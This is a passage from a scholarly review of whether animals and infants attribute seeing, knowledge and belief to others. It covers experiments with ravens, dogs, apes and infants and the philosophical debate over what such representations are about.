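They compare the raven to a gazelle that hears a tiger in a thicket and runs away without needing to see it. They also point out that only birds that had passed the peephole training took part, so nobody knows whether the training was necessary.

The most serious problem with the experiment as a version of the goggles test is that any animal familiar with holes and walls can tell that a hole is a way through, so the peephole is not an arbitrary cue. Meltzoff and Brooks could show that experience mattered because they compared infants who had worn different blindfolds. To do the same, Bugnyar and colleagues would have needed ravens that had never looked through a peephole. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that ravens consider where an unseen competitor might be, but it does not show that they draw on their own experience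 of seeing when they do so.

In 2001, Emery and Clayton reported that scrub jays moved food they had hidden in front of another bird only if they had stolen other birds' food in the past. Emery and Clayton think that such a jay uses its own history as a thief to anticipate what the onlooker will do, which they call experience projection. They argue that an animal that simulates others in this way does not depend on links between cues and behaviour. But they are puzzled that the thieves had never watched the food they stole being hidden, so these jays could not have been recalling what it is like to see another bird hide food and then take it. Stealing may instead have taught the jays that hidden food is at risk when other birds are about.

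### Dogs and coloured tunnels

Lonardo and colleagues used colour as an arbitrary cue. They built a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque screen. Dogs could look through both tunnels from one side of the room, but could not see the screens from where they would later stand. The colour of the tunnel with the transparent screen varied from dog to dog.

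In the first experiment, the researchers checked whether the dogs had learned the difference between the screens. An experimenter sat out of sight behind the barriers, making chopping noises on a board, and 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel that would give them a view of her. Five more dogs never looked through that tunnel and did not continue. In the test, the experimenter looked into one of the tunnels as though at a bucket at the far end, which she could see only if the screen was transparent. The dogs first looked in the direction of her gaze on 60% of trials, more often than chance, but they did not follow her gaze more when she looked through the transparent screen. The data on looking time were about five times as probable if the screen made no difference as if it did.

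The dogs may have had good reason to follow her gaze either way, because the experimenter had put both buckets in place. A dog that attributed knowledge to her could have thought she was drawing its attention to a bucket she remembered. The second experiment therefore gave 60 other dogs a reason to care about what she could see. She forbade them to eat two pieces of food, one at the end of each tunnel, and either hid behind a curtain between the tunnels or left the room. The dogs took longer to steal when she was behind the curtain than when she had left, so her presence mattered to them, but they did not go first for the food she could not see.

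This failure is more informative than the one in the chimpanzee pilot, because the samples were larger and the dogs in the first experiment had shown that they knew which tunnel was which. It still does not show that dogs cannot pass, because they may have had too little motivation to avoid the visible food. Nothing happened to a dog that stole it first, and most dogs ended up eating both pieces. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in plain view. If the dogs then avoided the food that the experimenter could see, lack of motivation could no longer explain the earlier failure.

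### Passing the test without the idea of seeing

Andrews and the philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a chimpanzee could pass the visor test by learning that one can't do things while wearing the opaque bucket. Having stumbled around in it herself, she expects anyone wearing it to be useless at handing out food, so she begs from the person who isn't wearing it. This is the second rival hypothesis that Roche's discussion brought out, in which she uses her own experience without attributing experience to anyone else.

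Generalising from herself to someone else does not answer the objection, because the subject transfers a fact about what wearers can do and does not need to know why. The objection is therefore good wherever the object disables the wearer. An infant who has worn an opaque blindfold, for example, might expect little of a blindfolded adult and pay less attention to where the adult turns. The objection is harder to apply to Karg's boxes, because nobody wore anything and the experimenter could move as usual.

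Robert Lurz's objection covers more cases. He thinks a chimpanzee could have a concept of opacity that is as basic as a concept of colour. If she sees something behind a barrier, she takes the barrier not to be opaque. If she knows something is there but can't see it, she takes the barrier to be opaque. She can then follow the rule that an agent goes for food when no opaque barrier lies on the straight line between his open eyes and the food. The psychologist Josef Perner has proposed a similar rule. In both cases the animal uses her own sight to classify the barrier, but she learns only about the barrier.

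| Test | Rule about what one can do | Rule about the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Infants and blindfolds | People can't do much with this on | This cloth is opaque, even close up |
| Chimpanzees and boxes | Nobody finds food under this lid from over there | This lid is opaque from over there |
| Ravens and the peephole | Food gets taken when the hole is open | There is a clear path through the hole |
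| Dogs and tunnels | Nobody gets at food through this tunnel | This tunnel has something opaque in it |

Heyes accepts that animals could in principle pass in this way, but she does not think Lurz and Perner have given a reason to reject the test. There is no independent evidence that animals, or humans, think of opacity as Lurz describes, and nobody has designed an experiment that could provide it. Until that changes, she sees their proposals as ordinary examples of how evidence never singles out one theory. She concludes that success in a goggles test would not prove that an animal fully understands seeing, but would be "a step in the right direction".

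Two features of the experiments support her. The first is that the trick blindfold and the lid with the see-through side both looked opaque to the subject during the test. A subject who simply classed them as opaque would get the wrong answer, so the subject needs the idea that a thing can be clear from one place and opaque from another. Lonardo and colleagues make the related point that such barriers are opaque or transparent only in relation to a visual system that looks at them from somewhere. A sceptic can still describe this as a fact about the barrier and a position, but that is now close to describing what can be seen from there.

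Second, the dogs failed even though they seem to have had everything that Lurz's rule requires. They knew which tunnel they could see through, and earlier studies reviewed by Lonardo and colleagues suggest that dogs notice when a visible barrier blocks a person's view. If low motivation does not explain the failure, then knowing which barriers are opaque and caring about lines of gaze are not enough, and an animal that passes has combined the two in a way that dogs do not. It could have done so by using the idea that others see, or by working out a line of gaze while remembering a feature of the barrier that is no longer visible.

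### What would now satisfy Povinelli

Povinelli and Vonk proposed the visor test to meet their own demand. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), Povinelli writes that the philosophers' debates, including Lurz's contribution, have left him "far less sanguine" about their proposals, and he refers to a discussion he published with Shaun Gallagher in 2012. He recalls having no answer when a philosopher asked him after a lecture whether he could have credited his chimpanzees with a theory of mind even if they had responded as humans would.

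He now calls the logical problem the "asymmetric dependency problem", because representing that someone sees depends on representing the perceptible facts that show it, but not the other way round. He still holds that representing those facts is enough to explain the results of any experiment in which an animal has to predict what others will do. The visor test is such an experiment, since the chimpanzee has to predict who will respond to her.

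Povinelli is not persuaded by appeals to novelty. An experimenter needs a task that is familiar enough for the animal to make sense of, yet new enough that its existing categories do not supply the answer, and Povinelli says nobody has a principled way to strike this balance. Tomasello once interrupted one of Povinelli's lectures to object that the chimpanzees had never seen the transparent barriers before. Povinelli responds that categories are abstract, so they apply to things an animal has never seen. This is a good reason not to infer mindreading from novelty alone, but it doesn't establish which abstract categories chimpanzees have.

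Povinelli also doubts that more controls would help. In a 2018 experiment by Lurz and colleagues, chimpanzees could beg from a person whose back was turned. They begged more when they could see her face in a mirror, or when she looked over her shoulder, than when a photograph of her face was in the mirror's place. Lurz and colleagues took this as evidence that the chimpanzees understood seeing. Povinelli objects that a reflection, unlike a photograph, looks like a real face with depth. Making the photograph more lifelike would not solve the problem, because the chimpanzees would beg from it too once it looked enough like a face.

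Povinelli offers a seven-step procedure for checking any experiment. It involves listing everything the animal must perceive and all its relevant past experience, then writing out the best argument from these to the conclusion that the animal represents a mental state. The last step, as in Lurz's recipe, is to delete the mental state and ask whether the rest is enough. Povinelli has found no experiment that survives this step, though he does not say that none ever could. He writes that his conclusion will stand until someone refutes the argument, which "may or may not be possible", or develops procedures of a different kind. Kuznar and colleagues are similarly sceptical about ravens, "barring a drastic, fundamental shift" in testing methods.

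He denies that this makes him a behaviourist, as Halina had charged, because he explains what chimpanzees do by their mental states. He is right, but Halina's dilemma doesn't depend on his being a behaviourist.

The last step of his procedure will always succeed if the question is whether some possible creature could pass without the idea of seeing. But whether the perceptible facts are enough for a particular animal depends on what it can do with them. The dogs knew which tunnel was transparent and could see where the experimenter was looking, but this did not help them. An experiment can therefore test whether an animal that has the perceptible facts also draws the conclusion, though it can't show by itself that the animal did so by thinking about what someone else sees.

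## Tests that rely on false belief and ignorance

An observer who predicts what a mistaken agent will do from the facts alone gets the wrong answer, as most three-year-olds do in the Maxi task. To get the right answer by thinking about the agent's belief, the observer must represent the same scene in two ways. Suppose a chimpanzee watches a person put a banana in a box and leave, and then watches someone else move the banana to a basket. The chimpanzee must represent the banana as being in the basket to guide her own actions, and as still being in the box to predict where the first person will go.

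In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby use maps to explain why representing a false belief requires more of an observer than representing ignorance. In one case, a banana is in a basket, but a man thinks it is somewhere else. An observer who can only make his map by copying hers and deleting things has two options. If she deletes the banana, she represents him as not knowing where it is, but she can't predict where he will look. If she leaves it on the map, she will wrongly predict that he will look in the basket. To predict correctly, she has to give him a map that contradicts hers.

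A behaviour reader can reach the same answer using only her own picture of the world. She needs only the rule that agents search for things where they last faced them, and the memory that this person was facing the box when the banana went in and was away when it came out. Neither remembered fact contradicts anything else in her picture. The psychologists Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed a similar rule for infants in 2005, and researchers have to account for it in every test that moves an object without the agent seeing.

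### Competing for hidden food

In 2007, Penn and Povinelli proposed a food competition with five buckets. The extra buckets make lucky guesses rarer and give experimenters more ways to move the food, so that following different rules leads to different buckets.

One bucket holds a large piece of banana, another holds a small piece, and three are empty. A competitor chooses first, behind a screen, and the subject then gets one choice. In training, the competitor watches all the food go in and always takes the large piece, so the subject learns to go for the small one. The experimenters then vary what he sees:

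| What the competitor sees | Her best choice | "Take the small piece" | "The large piece is safe if he wasn't facing it when it was put where it is now" | "He goes where he last faced the large piece" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Small | Right | Right | Right |
| Nothing | Large | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The hiding, but not a later swap of the two pieces | Large | Wrong | Right | Right |
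| The hiding, but not that someone took the large piece out and put it back | Small | Right | Wrong | Right |

Training alone would teach her the first rule. Povinelli and Vonk offered the second for the experiment by Hare and colleagues. It fails in the last row because an unseen move that ends where it began leaves the competitor's belief true. An observer who thinks that any unseen move makes the competitor ignorant will make the same mistake. The third rule passes in every row because the competitor's beliefs in this game depend entirely on what he last faced. To distinguish using this rule from representing belief, experimenters would need a competitor whose beliefs have some other source, or a barrier like those in the self-experience tests.

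Tomasello describes a simpler game that chimpanzees have played with three buckets. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues hid one piece of food while both the subject and a competitor watched, and another while only the subject watched. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subjects' sight, subjects avoided the piece that both had seen. When subjects chose first, they had no preference, so they weren't simply avoiding any food that a rival had looked at. This is a test of knowledge, and either of the last two rules in the table would pass it. The 2008 report also covered false belief, and its title, "Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe", gives both results.

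### Where apes look

Apes had failed several tests in which they had to choose food on the basis of someone's false belief. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tried a less demanding measure that required no choice. They showed apes short films and used an infrared eye tracker to record where the apes looked.

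The films starred a person in a King Kong suit. In the first experiment, King Kong hit a man on the back and hid in one of two haystacks, and the man came after him with a stick. In the second, King Kong stole a stone from the man and hid it in one of two boxes. Each ape first saw two familiarisation films in which the man watched the hiding and then searched in the right place, once on each side. It then saw one of two test films:

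- **Seen move:** the man watched King Kong (or the stone) go to one place and then to the other. He left, and King Kong went away, taking the stone with him in the second experiment.
- **Unseen move:** the man watched only the first hiding. The move to the other place and the removal both happened while he was out.

In both versions the man came back with a false belief, and both hiding places were empty. An ape that always looked at the last hiding place would be right only when the man had seen the move, and one that always looked at the first would be right only when he had not. The man then walked or reached down the middle for four and a half seconds. Twelve adults who saw only this part of the films could not tell which side he would choose.

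In the first experiment, Krupenye and colleagues tested 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Thirty of them looked at a haystack during the approach, and 20 of those looked first at the one where the man believed King Kong to be. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. In the second experiment, 22 of 30 apes looked at a box, and 17 looked first at the expected one. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time. The combined result for the 29 apes that took part in both experiments was strong (*p* = 0.001), and the two versions gave similar results.

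The supplement to the paper contains some weaker results. When Krupenye and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the same apes, showing each ape the other version, the split was 19 to 12, which is not significant on its own. The results from the familiarisation films are more puzzling. In those films the man knew where the object was, so an ape that can predict a mistaken man should find him easy to predict. Yet the apes' preference for the correct side was not significant in the original films, and was only marginally significant when the researchers added data from the repeat. They suggest that some apes needed these films to get used to the story. But the apes' first looks still split 15 to 16 in the second familiarisation film of the repeat, when they already knew the story, so first looks seem to be a noisy measure of what an ape expects.

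Krupenye and colleagues accept that the rule "agents search for things where they last saw them" could in principle explain their results. They argue that it cannot easily explain everything else apes do in such experiments, particularly how they use their own experience with barriers. They also made the events as odd as possible, so that no ape would have a ready-made rule for a man attacking a haystack. Povinelli's reply to arguments from novelty applies here, because the rule "went after what he last faced" is abstract enough to include haystacks. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, finds the argument from other experiments intuitive but says it is only a working hypothesis until someone tests it against the alternatives.

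Tomasello, who co-wrote the paper, has since become doubtful for another reason. He holds that understanding a belief means understanding that someone's perspective may differ from the objective situation, and he thinks an ape can look towards a box without comparing the two. He also points to the failures on tests that require a choice. But *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, a 2017 paper he also co-wrote, reports that apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. Helping is an action, so his objection about looking does not obviously apply to it.

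### Could attention and memory explain it?

Heyes offered a rival explanation, similar to her account of Bugnyar's ravens, that uses neither mindreading nor a rule about agents. The man's return might remind the apes where the object was when he was last on screen, leading them to look there. Or the layout of man, boxes and object just before he disappeared might have become a cue that drew their eyes to one side when he came back. Human adults pick up such cues without noticing when they search displays of meaningless shapes. She suggested repeating the experiment with inanimate objects in place of the man, since ordinary memory and attention should work the same way for both.

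The original team did this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes paid attention to the important events but made far fewer anticipatory looks, and those looks showed no significant tendency towards the correct side. This counts against Heyes's account, which predicts the same looks in both cases. The evidence would be stronger if the apes had looked just as often but performed at chance, because a real preference is easier to miss with fewer looks. The control does not test Perner and Ruffman's rule, which is about agents and so also predicts that apes will expect nothing in particular of a shape.

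### A barrier and a false belief together

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the film with the kind of barrier used in tests of self-experience. They tested 47 apes, most of them from the earlier study. For about five minutes, each ape sat in front of a white cloth screen decorated with tinsel while an experimenter showed it food and objects beside the screen and then behind it. For 24 apes the cloth was a mesh they could see through from close up, and for the other 23 it was opaque. From a distance the two screens looked the same.

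The apes later watched a version of the unseen-move film in which the man, after seeing King Kong hide the object, scuttled behind the screen instead of leaving the room. His legs showed underneath. King Kong then moved the object to the other box and finally took it away. Apes that knew the screen as opaque should expect the man to search the first box. Apes that knew it as see-through should think he had watched everything, so they should have no reason to expect him at either box. All the apes watched the same film, and none had seen anyone else use the screen before.

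The groups differed as predicted in total looking time over the six seconds in which he reached (*p* = 0.033). The opaque group looked longer at the first box, and the see-through group had no significant preference. The groups did not differ in their first looks. Among the apes that looked at either box, seven of 13 in the opaque group and six of 17 in the see-through group looked first at the predicted one.

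Kano and colleagues say that looking time has been the more consistent measure in studies with humans, perhaps because it draws on a longer period. But the 2016 study used first looks as its main measure, and its looking times favoured the expected side only in its second experiment. As with Karg's two tasks, having two measures makes a false positive more likely. With only 30 apes contributing data, the result needs an independent replication that names looking time in advance as the main measure.

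If the result holds up, the simple rule about where agents last faced something no longer works, because the man faced the same way in front of both groups. Kano and colleagues describe a rule that would work: agents search in the last place to which they had a line of sight "unobstructed by a learned property of a barrier". This is Lurz's rule about opacity with a memory added. Apes could still be using it, but they would need to keep a record, for each agent, of where each thing was when that agent last had a clear view of it.

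Such a record is close to what Butterfill and Apperly call registration. On their account, an agent encounters an object when it is in his field of view, and registers it at the place where he last encountered it. Kano and colleagues accept that their apes might track registration instead of belief, and the two can lead to different predictions. Suppose a person sees a toy go into the left box with its red side showing, and later sees it cross to the right box with its blue side showing. If he doesn't realise that it is a single toy, he will look for the red one on the left. An observer who only records where he last encountered the toy will expect him to look on the right. Tests of false beliefs about which object is which could therefore distinguish tracking belief from tracking registration, and Kano and colleagues recommend them for apes. These tests would not distinguish tracking registration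 from using the rule about lines of sight, because either would lead an observer to wrongly expect the person to look on the right.

### The same dispute about infants

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon started the argument about infants in 2005 by reporting that 15-month-olds seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. This was surprising because children fail the Maxi task until about age four. Their method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that contradict their expectations, as *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* explains in a review of such tests. If an infant thinks a woman believes her toy is in one box, the infant should look longer when the woman reaches into the other box, even though the toy is really there.

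Perner and Ruffman replied in the same year with two explanations that don't involve belief. The first is the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which an infant might have learned or been born with. The second, more basic explanation is that an infant who sees the woman, the toy and the box together associates the three, and then looks longer at a later scene that breaks up this combination.

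Heyes has a third explanation, which Pierre Jacob summarises in Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* She supposes that infants take in only colours, shapes and movements, and look longer at a scene the more it differs from those they remember. Later events can disrupt their memory of earlier ones, so how new a scene seems depends on which events they still remember.

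Anticipatory looking was meant to rule out explanations based on association and novelty, because the infant looks before the person has done anything that could surprise the infant. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. The ape films copied their design, including the seen-move and unseen-move versions. The rule that people search for things where they last saw them fits the infant results as well as it fits the ape results.

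Several laboratories tried to repeat these results and published their findings in 2018. Kano and colleagues report that the attempts succeeded overall for the seen move but not for the unseen one, in adults as well as infants. For the unseen move, one study found that people performed at chance, and two found that they looked at the wrong place more often than chance would predict. Kano and colleagues suggest that these people may just have been looking at the last place the object had been. Doing so gives the right answer for the seen move and the wrong one for the unseen move, so it would produce the whole pattern without any thought about what the agent believes or last saw. The study that found chance performance was by Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues, and its title states that four-year-olds anticipated correctly but two- and three-year-olds did not. Four is close to the age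 at which children pass the Maxi task.

Baillargeon, Southgate and David Buttelmann responded that the replications differed from the originals in procedure, and that such a test works only if viewers are absorbed in the agent's actions. This may be true, and the apes may have found King Kong more absorbing than toddlers find puppets and boxes. But an effect that appears only under conditions nobody has yet identified is poor evidence for a basic human ability. The ape results are also odd, because apes reportedly passed the version of the test that has been hardest to replicate in humans, whose mindreading nobody doubts.

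The 2011 blindfold experiment by Senju and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence. It used the seen-move version, where looking at the last hiding place gives the right answer. But infants who had worn the trick blindfold saw the same film and did not look there, so a habit of looking at that place cannot explain the difference between the groups. Heyes suggests that infants who have worn an opaque blindfold find it more distracting, and may therefore have missed the toy being removed. Kano and colleagues checked for a similar effect in their apes and found that the two groups paid the same attention to the screen and to the object's movements, so distraction is unlikely to explain the apes' result.

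### Knowledge and ignorance

If belief attribution is this hard to test, researchers might do better to study knowledge attribution, and Phillips and Norby argue that they should have done so all along. Someone can falsely believe that the banana is in the box, but can't falsely know or see that it is. An observer who represents someone as knowing or seeing something must therefore take it to be true herself, which is why critics of Premack and Woodruff distrusted such representations as evidence. Phillips and Norby reply that an observer can still represent someone else as knowing less than she does. Phillips and other colleagues later defended the priority of knowledge in *Knowledge before Belief*.

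Phillips and Norby require two things of a mindreader. She must track the other agent's understanding of the situation, updating her representation of it as it changes, and she must keep it separate from her own. They write `M_S` for the set of things that the observer takes to be true, and `M_O` for the set that she represents the other as taking to be true. The possibilities are then:

- **No mindreading:** `M_O = M_S`. She predicts everyone from her own map.
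- **Knowledge and ignorance:** something in `M_S` may be missing from `M_O`, but nothing in `M_O` contradicts `M_S`.
- **Belief:** `M_O` may contain the opposite of something in `M_S`.

An observer of the middle kind cannot predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, but she can predict that someone who has not seen the chocolate won't go straight to it.

Two of Phillips and Norby's examples involve subjects that nobody would expect to pass the Maxi task. On an island off Puerto Rico, Laurie Santos and colleagues offered free-ranging rhesus monkeys a grape in either of two boxes covered in bells, but the bells on one box had no ringers. When the experimenter had his head between his knees, 12 of 14 monkeys tried to steal from the silent box. When he was watching them, 11 of 16 went for the noisy one. Phillips and Norby call this a reversal, but 11 out of 16 is within the range of chance,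 so it is safer to say that the preference for silence disappeared. In the other example, from Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues, 12-month-olds saw an adult take an interest in one of two objects, such as a stapler. The objects then moved, and the adult began to search. Infants pointed to the object she had been interested in, but only if she had not seen where it went.

Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported a similar result with bonobos in 2025. The bonobos pointed to hidden food more for a partner who did not know where it was than for one who did. A rule about when food is safe to steal does not cover pointing it out to somebody, but a broader behavioural category covers both. An animal that sorts people by whether they were facing the food when it was hidden can use this category to decide when to steal and when to point, as in Whiten's diagram of one variable with several responses.

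Alia Martin and Santos doubt that these successes require even a concept of ignorance. As Phillips and Norby describe their proposal, a monkey has only one map and keeps track of whether another agent is aware of the situation. She predicts the agent's behaviour from her own map if he is aware, and otherwise makes no prediction. In symbols, `M_O` is either the whole of `M_S` or nothing. Phillips and Norby consider this half of a theory of mind, because the monkey never represents the world as the other agent takes it to be.

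The two proposals make different predictions about a competitor who knows only part of what the subject knows. In Kaminski's three-bucket game, the competitor knew about one piece of food but not the other. A chimpanzee who treated him as aware of everything would expect him to take either piece, and one who treated him as unaware would expect nothing in particular. Neither would have reason to avoid the piece that both animals had seen. Martin and Santos could answer that each bucket is a separate situation, of which the competitor is either aware or unaware. But a chimpanzee who keeps such a record for each bucket and each competitor has in effect built a second representation of the buckets, as that competitor knows them.

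A behaviour reader could draw the same distinction by noting which buckets the other individual was facing when the food went in. Phillips and Norby think that psychologists should treat this worry as they treat similar ones in other fields. To test whether infants represent number, for example, researchers change the number of dots while holding constant their size, their density and the area they cover. If infants still notice the change, they must be responding to number. The comparison is fair, but the usual tests of ignorance cannot separate the explanations in this way, because someone who has missed an event has normally also been absent, turned away or behind something. Karg's boxes and Kano's screen do better because they vary the subject's own experience instead. Schmelz and colleagues took another approach, in an experiment that Tomasello reviews. Their chimpanzees expected a competitor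 to choose a board that lay at a slant, as if there were food under it, over a board that lay flat. The competitor had not faced the food, so the chimpanzees could not have predicted his choice from a rule about what he last faced. They could, however, have predicted it by considering which board they would choose themselves.

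## What makes a representation about a mental state rather than its signs

A chimpanzee could pass every test described so far, and a sceptic could still say that her inner state is about lines of gaze, clear paths or opaque barriers instead of seeing. Buckner (2014), in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, argues that this objection is hardly specific to minds. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. A suitably shaped horse dressed as a cow would fool them if moos came from a hidden loudspeaker and some manure were splashed about. A sceptic could therefore say that people only think about cow-looks, moos and smells, because such thoughts would explain everything people do around cows.

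Suppose that 98 cows and two painted boards on a farm look like cows, and that ten more cows are hidden in fog. A visitor thinks "cow" about the hundred things that look like cows, but not about the ten hidden cows. Her thought matches looking like a cow in all 110 cases, but it matches being a cow in only 98. If a thought were about whatever it matches best, hers would be about looking like a cow, and she would not have been wrong about the boards.

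The problem of distal content is to explain how a representation can be about something in the world, such as a cow, rather than the nearby evidence that triggers it. Any theory on which people can think about cows has to solve this problem. Buckner challenges sceptics about mindreading to name a theory that lets people represent cows but doesn't let chimpanzees represent seeing. Penn and Povinelli suggest that an observer's state represents another's mental state if the two vary together "in a generally reliable manner". Buckner replies that this criterion helps their opponents, because sceptics themselves stress that a clear line of gaze is an excellent sign of seeing. A state that detects that line of gaze will therefore also vary quite reliably with seeing.

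### Lurz's fake bananas

Lurz hoped to settle the matter with a better experiment, in which what another animal sees and where its gaze falls lead to different predictions. He holds that an animal attributes seeing only if it can think of something as looking to another animal as it really isn't. His design has three stages:

1. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee learn about two sorts of banana. Real ones are yellow. Fake ones are orange, and from a distance only their colour gives them away. The subordinate learns that the dominant takes yellow bananas that he can see and reach, and leaves orange ones alone.
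2. The subordinate learns, without the dominant, about two kinds of transparent panel. Clear panels change nothing, but red panels make yellow things behind them look orange. She learns this with toys and never with bananas.
3. In the test, a yellow banana lies on her side of a red panel, and an orange banana lies on her side of a clear one. She gets a small head start.

The banana behind the red panel looks yellow to the subordinate female and orange to the dominant male. If she realises this, and assumes that he knows nothing about red panels, she should expect him to think the banana is fake, so she can safely take it. If she has only the rule that dominants take yellow bananas in their line of gaze, she should hold back, because the panel is transparent and the banana is in his line of gaze. Lurz concludes that no behaviour reader would take the yellow banana.

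Buckner objects that Lurz's rival hypothesis leaves out some of the cues. To work out that the banana looks orange to the dominant, the subordinate must notice the colour of the panel and the colour and shape of the thing behind it. By Lurz's own recipe, the behaviour reader can use all of these. She only has to treat two situations as alike:

- An animal has an unobstructed line of gaze to an orange object.
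- An animal has a line of gaze, through a red panel, to a yellow object of the same shape.

Buckner calls such a group a behavioural equivalence class, because an animal that doesn't know about the panels will behave the same way in either situation. The subordinate has watched the dominant leave orange bananas, so she expects him to leave a yellow one behind a red panel.

People form such classes too. Buckner describes a Japanese colleague who was learning to drive in Germany. In Japan, a flashing red light at night means stop, and a flashing yellow light means the driver has right of way. The colleague saw a German driver slow down for a flashing yellow light at an empty junction, and realised that yellow in Germany works like red in Japan. He could then predict that drivers on the other road would not give way, although he had never seen this happen. He did not need to consider how the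 lights looked to anyone.

The subordinate might have learned to group these situations by noticing that she first reacted to yellow toys behind the red panel as she would to orange toys. Experimenters could prevent this by only letting her watch the toys slide past behind the panels. But they can't prevent her from learning what she could apparently do with the toys, because whatever changes how a thing looks also changes this. A pencil standing in a glass of water, for example, looks bent, so it also looks graspable where it is not. The subordinate can therefore sort situations by what she could apparently do as well as by how things look. Buckner concludes that no additional control will remove this rival explanation.

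On both hypotheses, the subordinate now uses the same cues, groups the same situations together and makes the same prediction. The hypotheses differ on whether her grouping is about how things look to the dominant, and only a criterion for representation could decide that. By Penn and Povinelli's criterion for an `ms` variable, Buckner's supposed behaviour reader might already be a mindreader, because she treats outwardly unlike situations as the same. Lurz requires a general grasp of the difference between appearance and reality. The rival hypothesis does not attribute that to her, since she need not know about any other circumstances in which yellow things look orange. Researchers could therefore test whether she treats orange lamplight like the red panel. If she learned to, a sceptic could add lamplight to the class. Whether that reply is fair depends on whether learning new cues counts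 towards what a state is about.

### Dretske's answer

Philosophers who explain mental content by its causes need a way to exclude the wrong causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs make people think of dogs, but a blow to the head might too, and that thought should not count as being about blows to the head.

Teleosemantic theories appeal to function. Roughly, they hold that a state is about whatever explains why the creature's response has been useful. Lines of gaze have mattered to chimpanzees only because animals that face food usually see it, and then go and take it. Buckner says that if other chimpanzees had been blind and had found things with their hands, a line of gaze would not have become a sign of which food is safe. On the versions he attributes to David Papineau and Ruth Millikan, a state that could only ever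 respond to lines of gaze might still represent seeing.

That sets a very low standard for mindreading. An insect that froze whenever two eye-like spots pointed at it would represent being seen, provided its ancestors had escaped predators that way. Povinelli and his opponents did not disagree about whether chimpanzees can do that much. Claims about what would have happened to a species under different conditions are also hard to test, as Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes pointed out in 1994.

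Fred Dretske proposed a more demanding answer in 1986, which Buckner reworks, based on how a creature's use of evidence changes as it learns. If a farm visitor mistakes a painted board for a cow, she starts checking whether the thing moves. If she misses a cow standing in fog, she starts listening for breathing. Each change makes her thought "cow" track the presence of cows more closely and depend less on the looks she began with. The fact that the new cues indicate cows explains why she picked them up and dropped others, which no list of cues explains. On Buckner's version, a state represents a thing if the creature can notice some of its errors about that thing and revise the evidence it uses to avoid them, and if the revisions tend towards detecting that thing.

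Applied to chimpanzees, this separates "sees" from "has a line of gaze". Suppose a subordinate has always relied on whether the dominant's open eyes have a clear line to the food. One evening, it is too dark for him to see, and he walks past food right in front of him. Another day, he comes after food behind a wall because he has seen its reflection in a pool. If the subordinate's state was about his direct line of gaze, it was correct both times, because the line was clear in the dark and blocked by the wall. If it was about what he sees, it was wrong both times. If she afterwards discounts clear lines in the dark and allows for reflections, her state matches what he sees more closely than before, and his line of gaze less closely.

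Buckner accepts that such learning can have limits. An animal may be unable to master some cues, and its state may never correspond perfectly to seeing. He points out that educated humans fall short in the same way. David Landy and Robert Goldstone found that the spacing between symbols affected undergraduates' judgements of whether equations were valid, even among students who had done well in algebra. If thinking about validity required complete indifference to cues like spacing, those students would not have the concept of validity. Buckner also treats representation as a matter of degree, with no exact point at which an animal starts to represent seeing.

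The proposal suggests testing whether chimpanzees learn new signs of seeing from sounds, gestures or lighting, and whether they stop relying on an old sign when it no longer works, for instance with a blind competitor. Buckner's own design tests whether they can combine cues. The subordinate sees the barriers but not the food from one window, and the food but not the barriers from another. She can't see the dominant's eyes from either window. To choose the safe piece, she has to combine the two views. Buckner thinks it would be far-fetched to say that she perceives a line of gaze. A sceptic could answer that she works the line out, so learning about darkness or blindness would be better evidence than combining the two views.

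Existing evidence only partly supports the claim that chimpanzees represent what others see rather than just the signs of it. Buckner cites experiments in which chimpanzees take account of body orientation, barriers and the type of barrier, but sensitivity to a direct line of gaze could explain most of these results. Karg's experiment with boxes is stronger evidence by Buckner's criterion, because the chimpanzees acted on a newly learned sign of what the experimenter could see.

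A sceptic can accept Dretske's theory and say that chimpanzees learn to represent only lines of gaze. Buckner replies that content also depends on what an animal needs, and chimpanzees have no need to keep track of lines of gaze for their own sake. A subordinate chimpanzee wants to avoid a beating, and a dominant one will beat her because of what he sees. Buckner does not think this argument defeats every sceptic. For example, Povinelli has argued that chimpanzees choosing stones to crack nuts represent how hard a stone is to lift, not its weight. The argument doesn't rule this out, because effort is unpleasant in itself, so a chimpanzee has a reason to care about it whether or not it indicates anything else.

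However, the appeal to needs may also support the view that the subordinate's state is about behaviour. She most needs to know whether the dominant will come after her, so if her learning tends towards predicting attacks, her state could be about attacks. The best answer draws on the hub variable in Whiten's proposal. If she also uses the same state to predict when begging will work and when she can mate unnoticed, the common factor in its uses is whether somebody can see, not whether somebody will attack. Buckner's criterion therefore works best for a state that guides many different responses and keeps improving as a guide to all of them. Buckner's later *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* defends this kind of theory for mental states in general, against theories on which content depends on a creature's past.

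### Tracking beliefs without representing them

An animal can benefit from facts about other minds without thinking about minds. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, illustrate this with Sinéad, who has no idea of toxins but treats foul-smelling food as dangerous. She doesn't offer it to her friends or hide it from competitors. Because foul smells often indicate toxins, she tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odours. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief has "something like an odour", a simpler thing that someone could represent to track beliefs.

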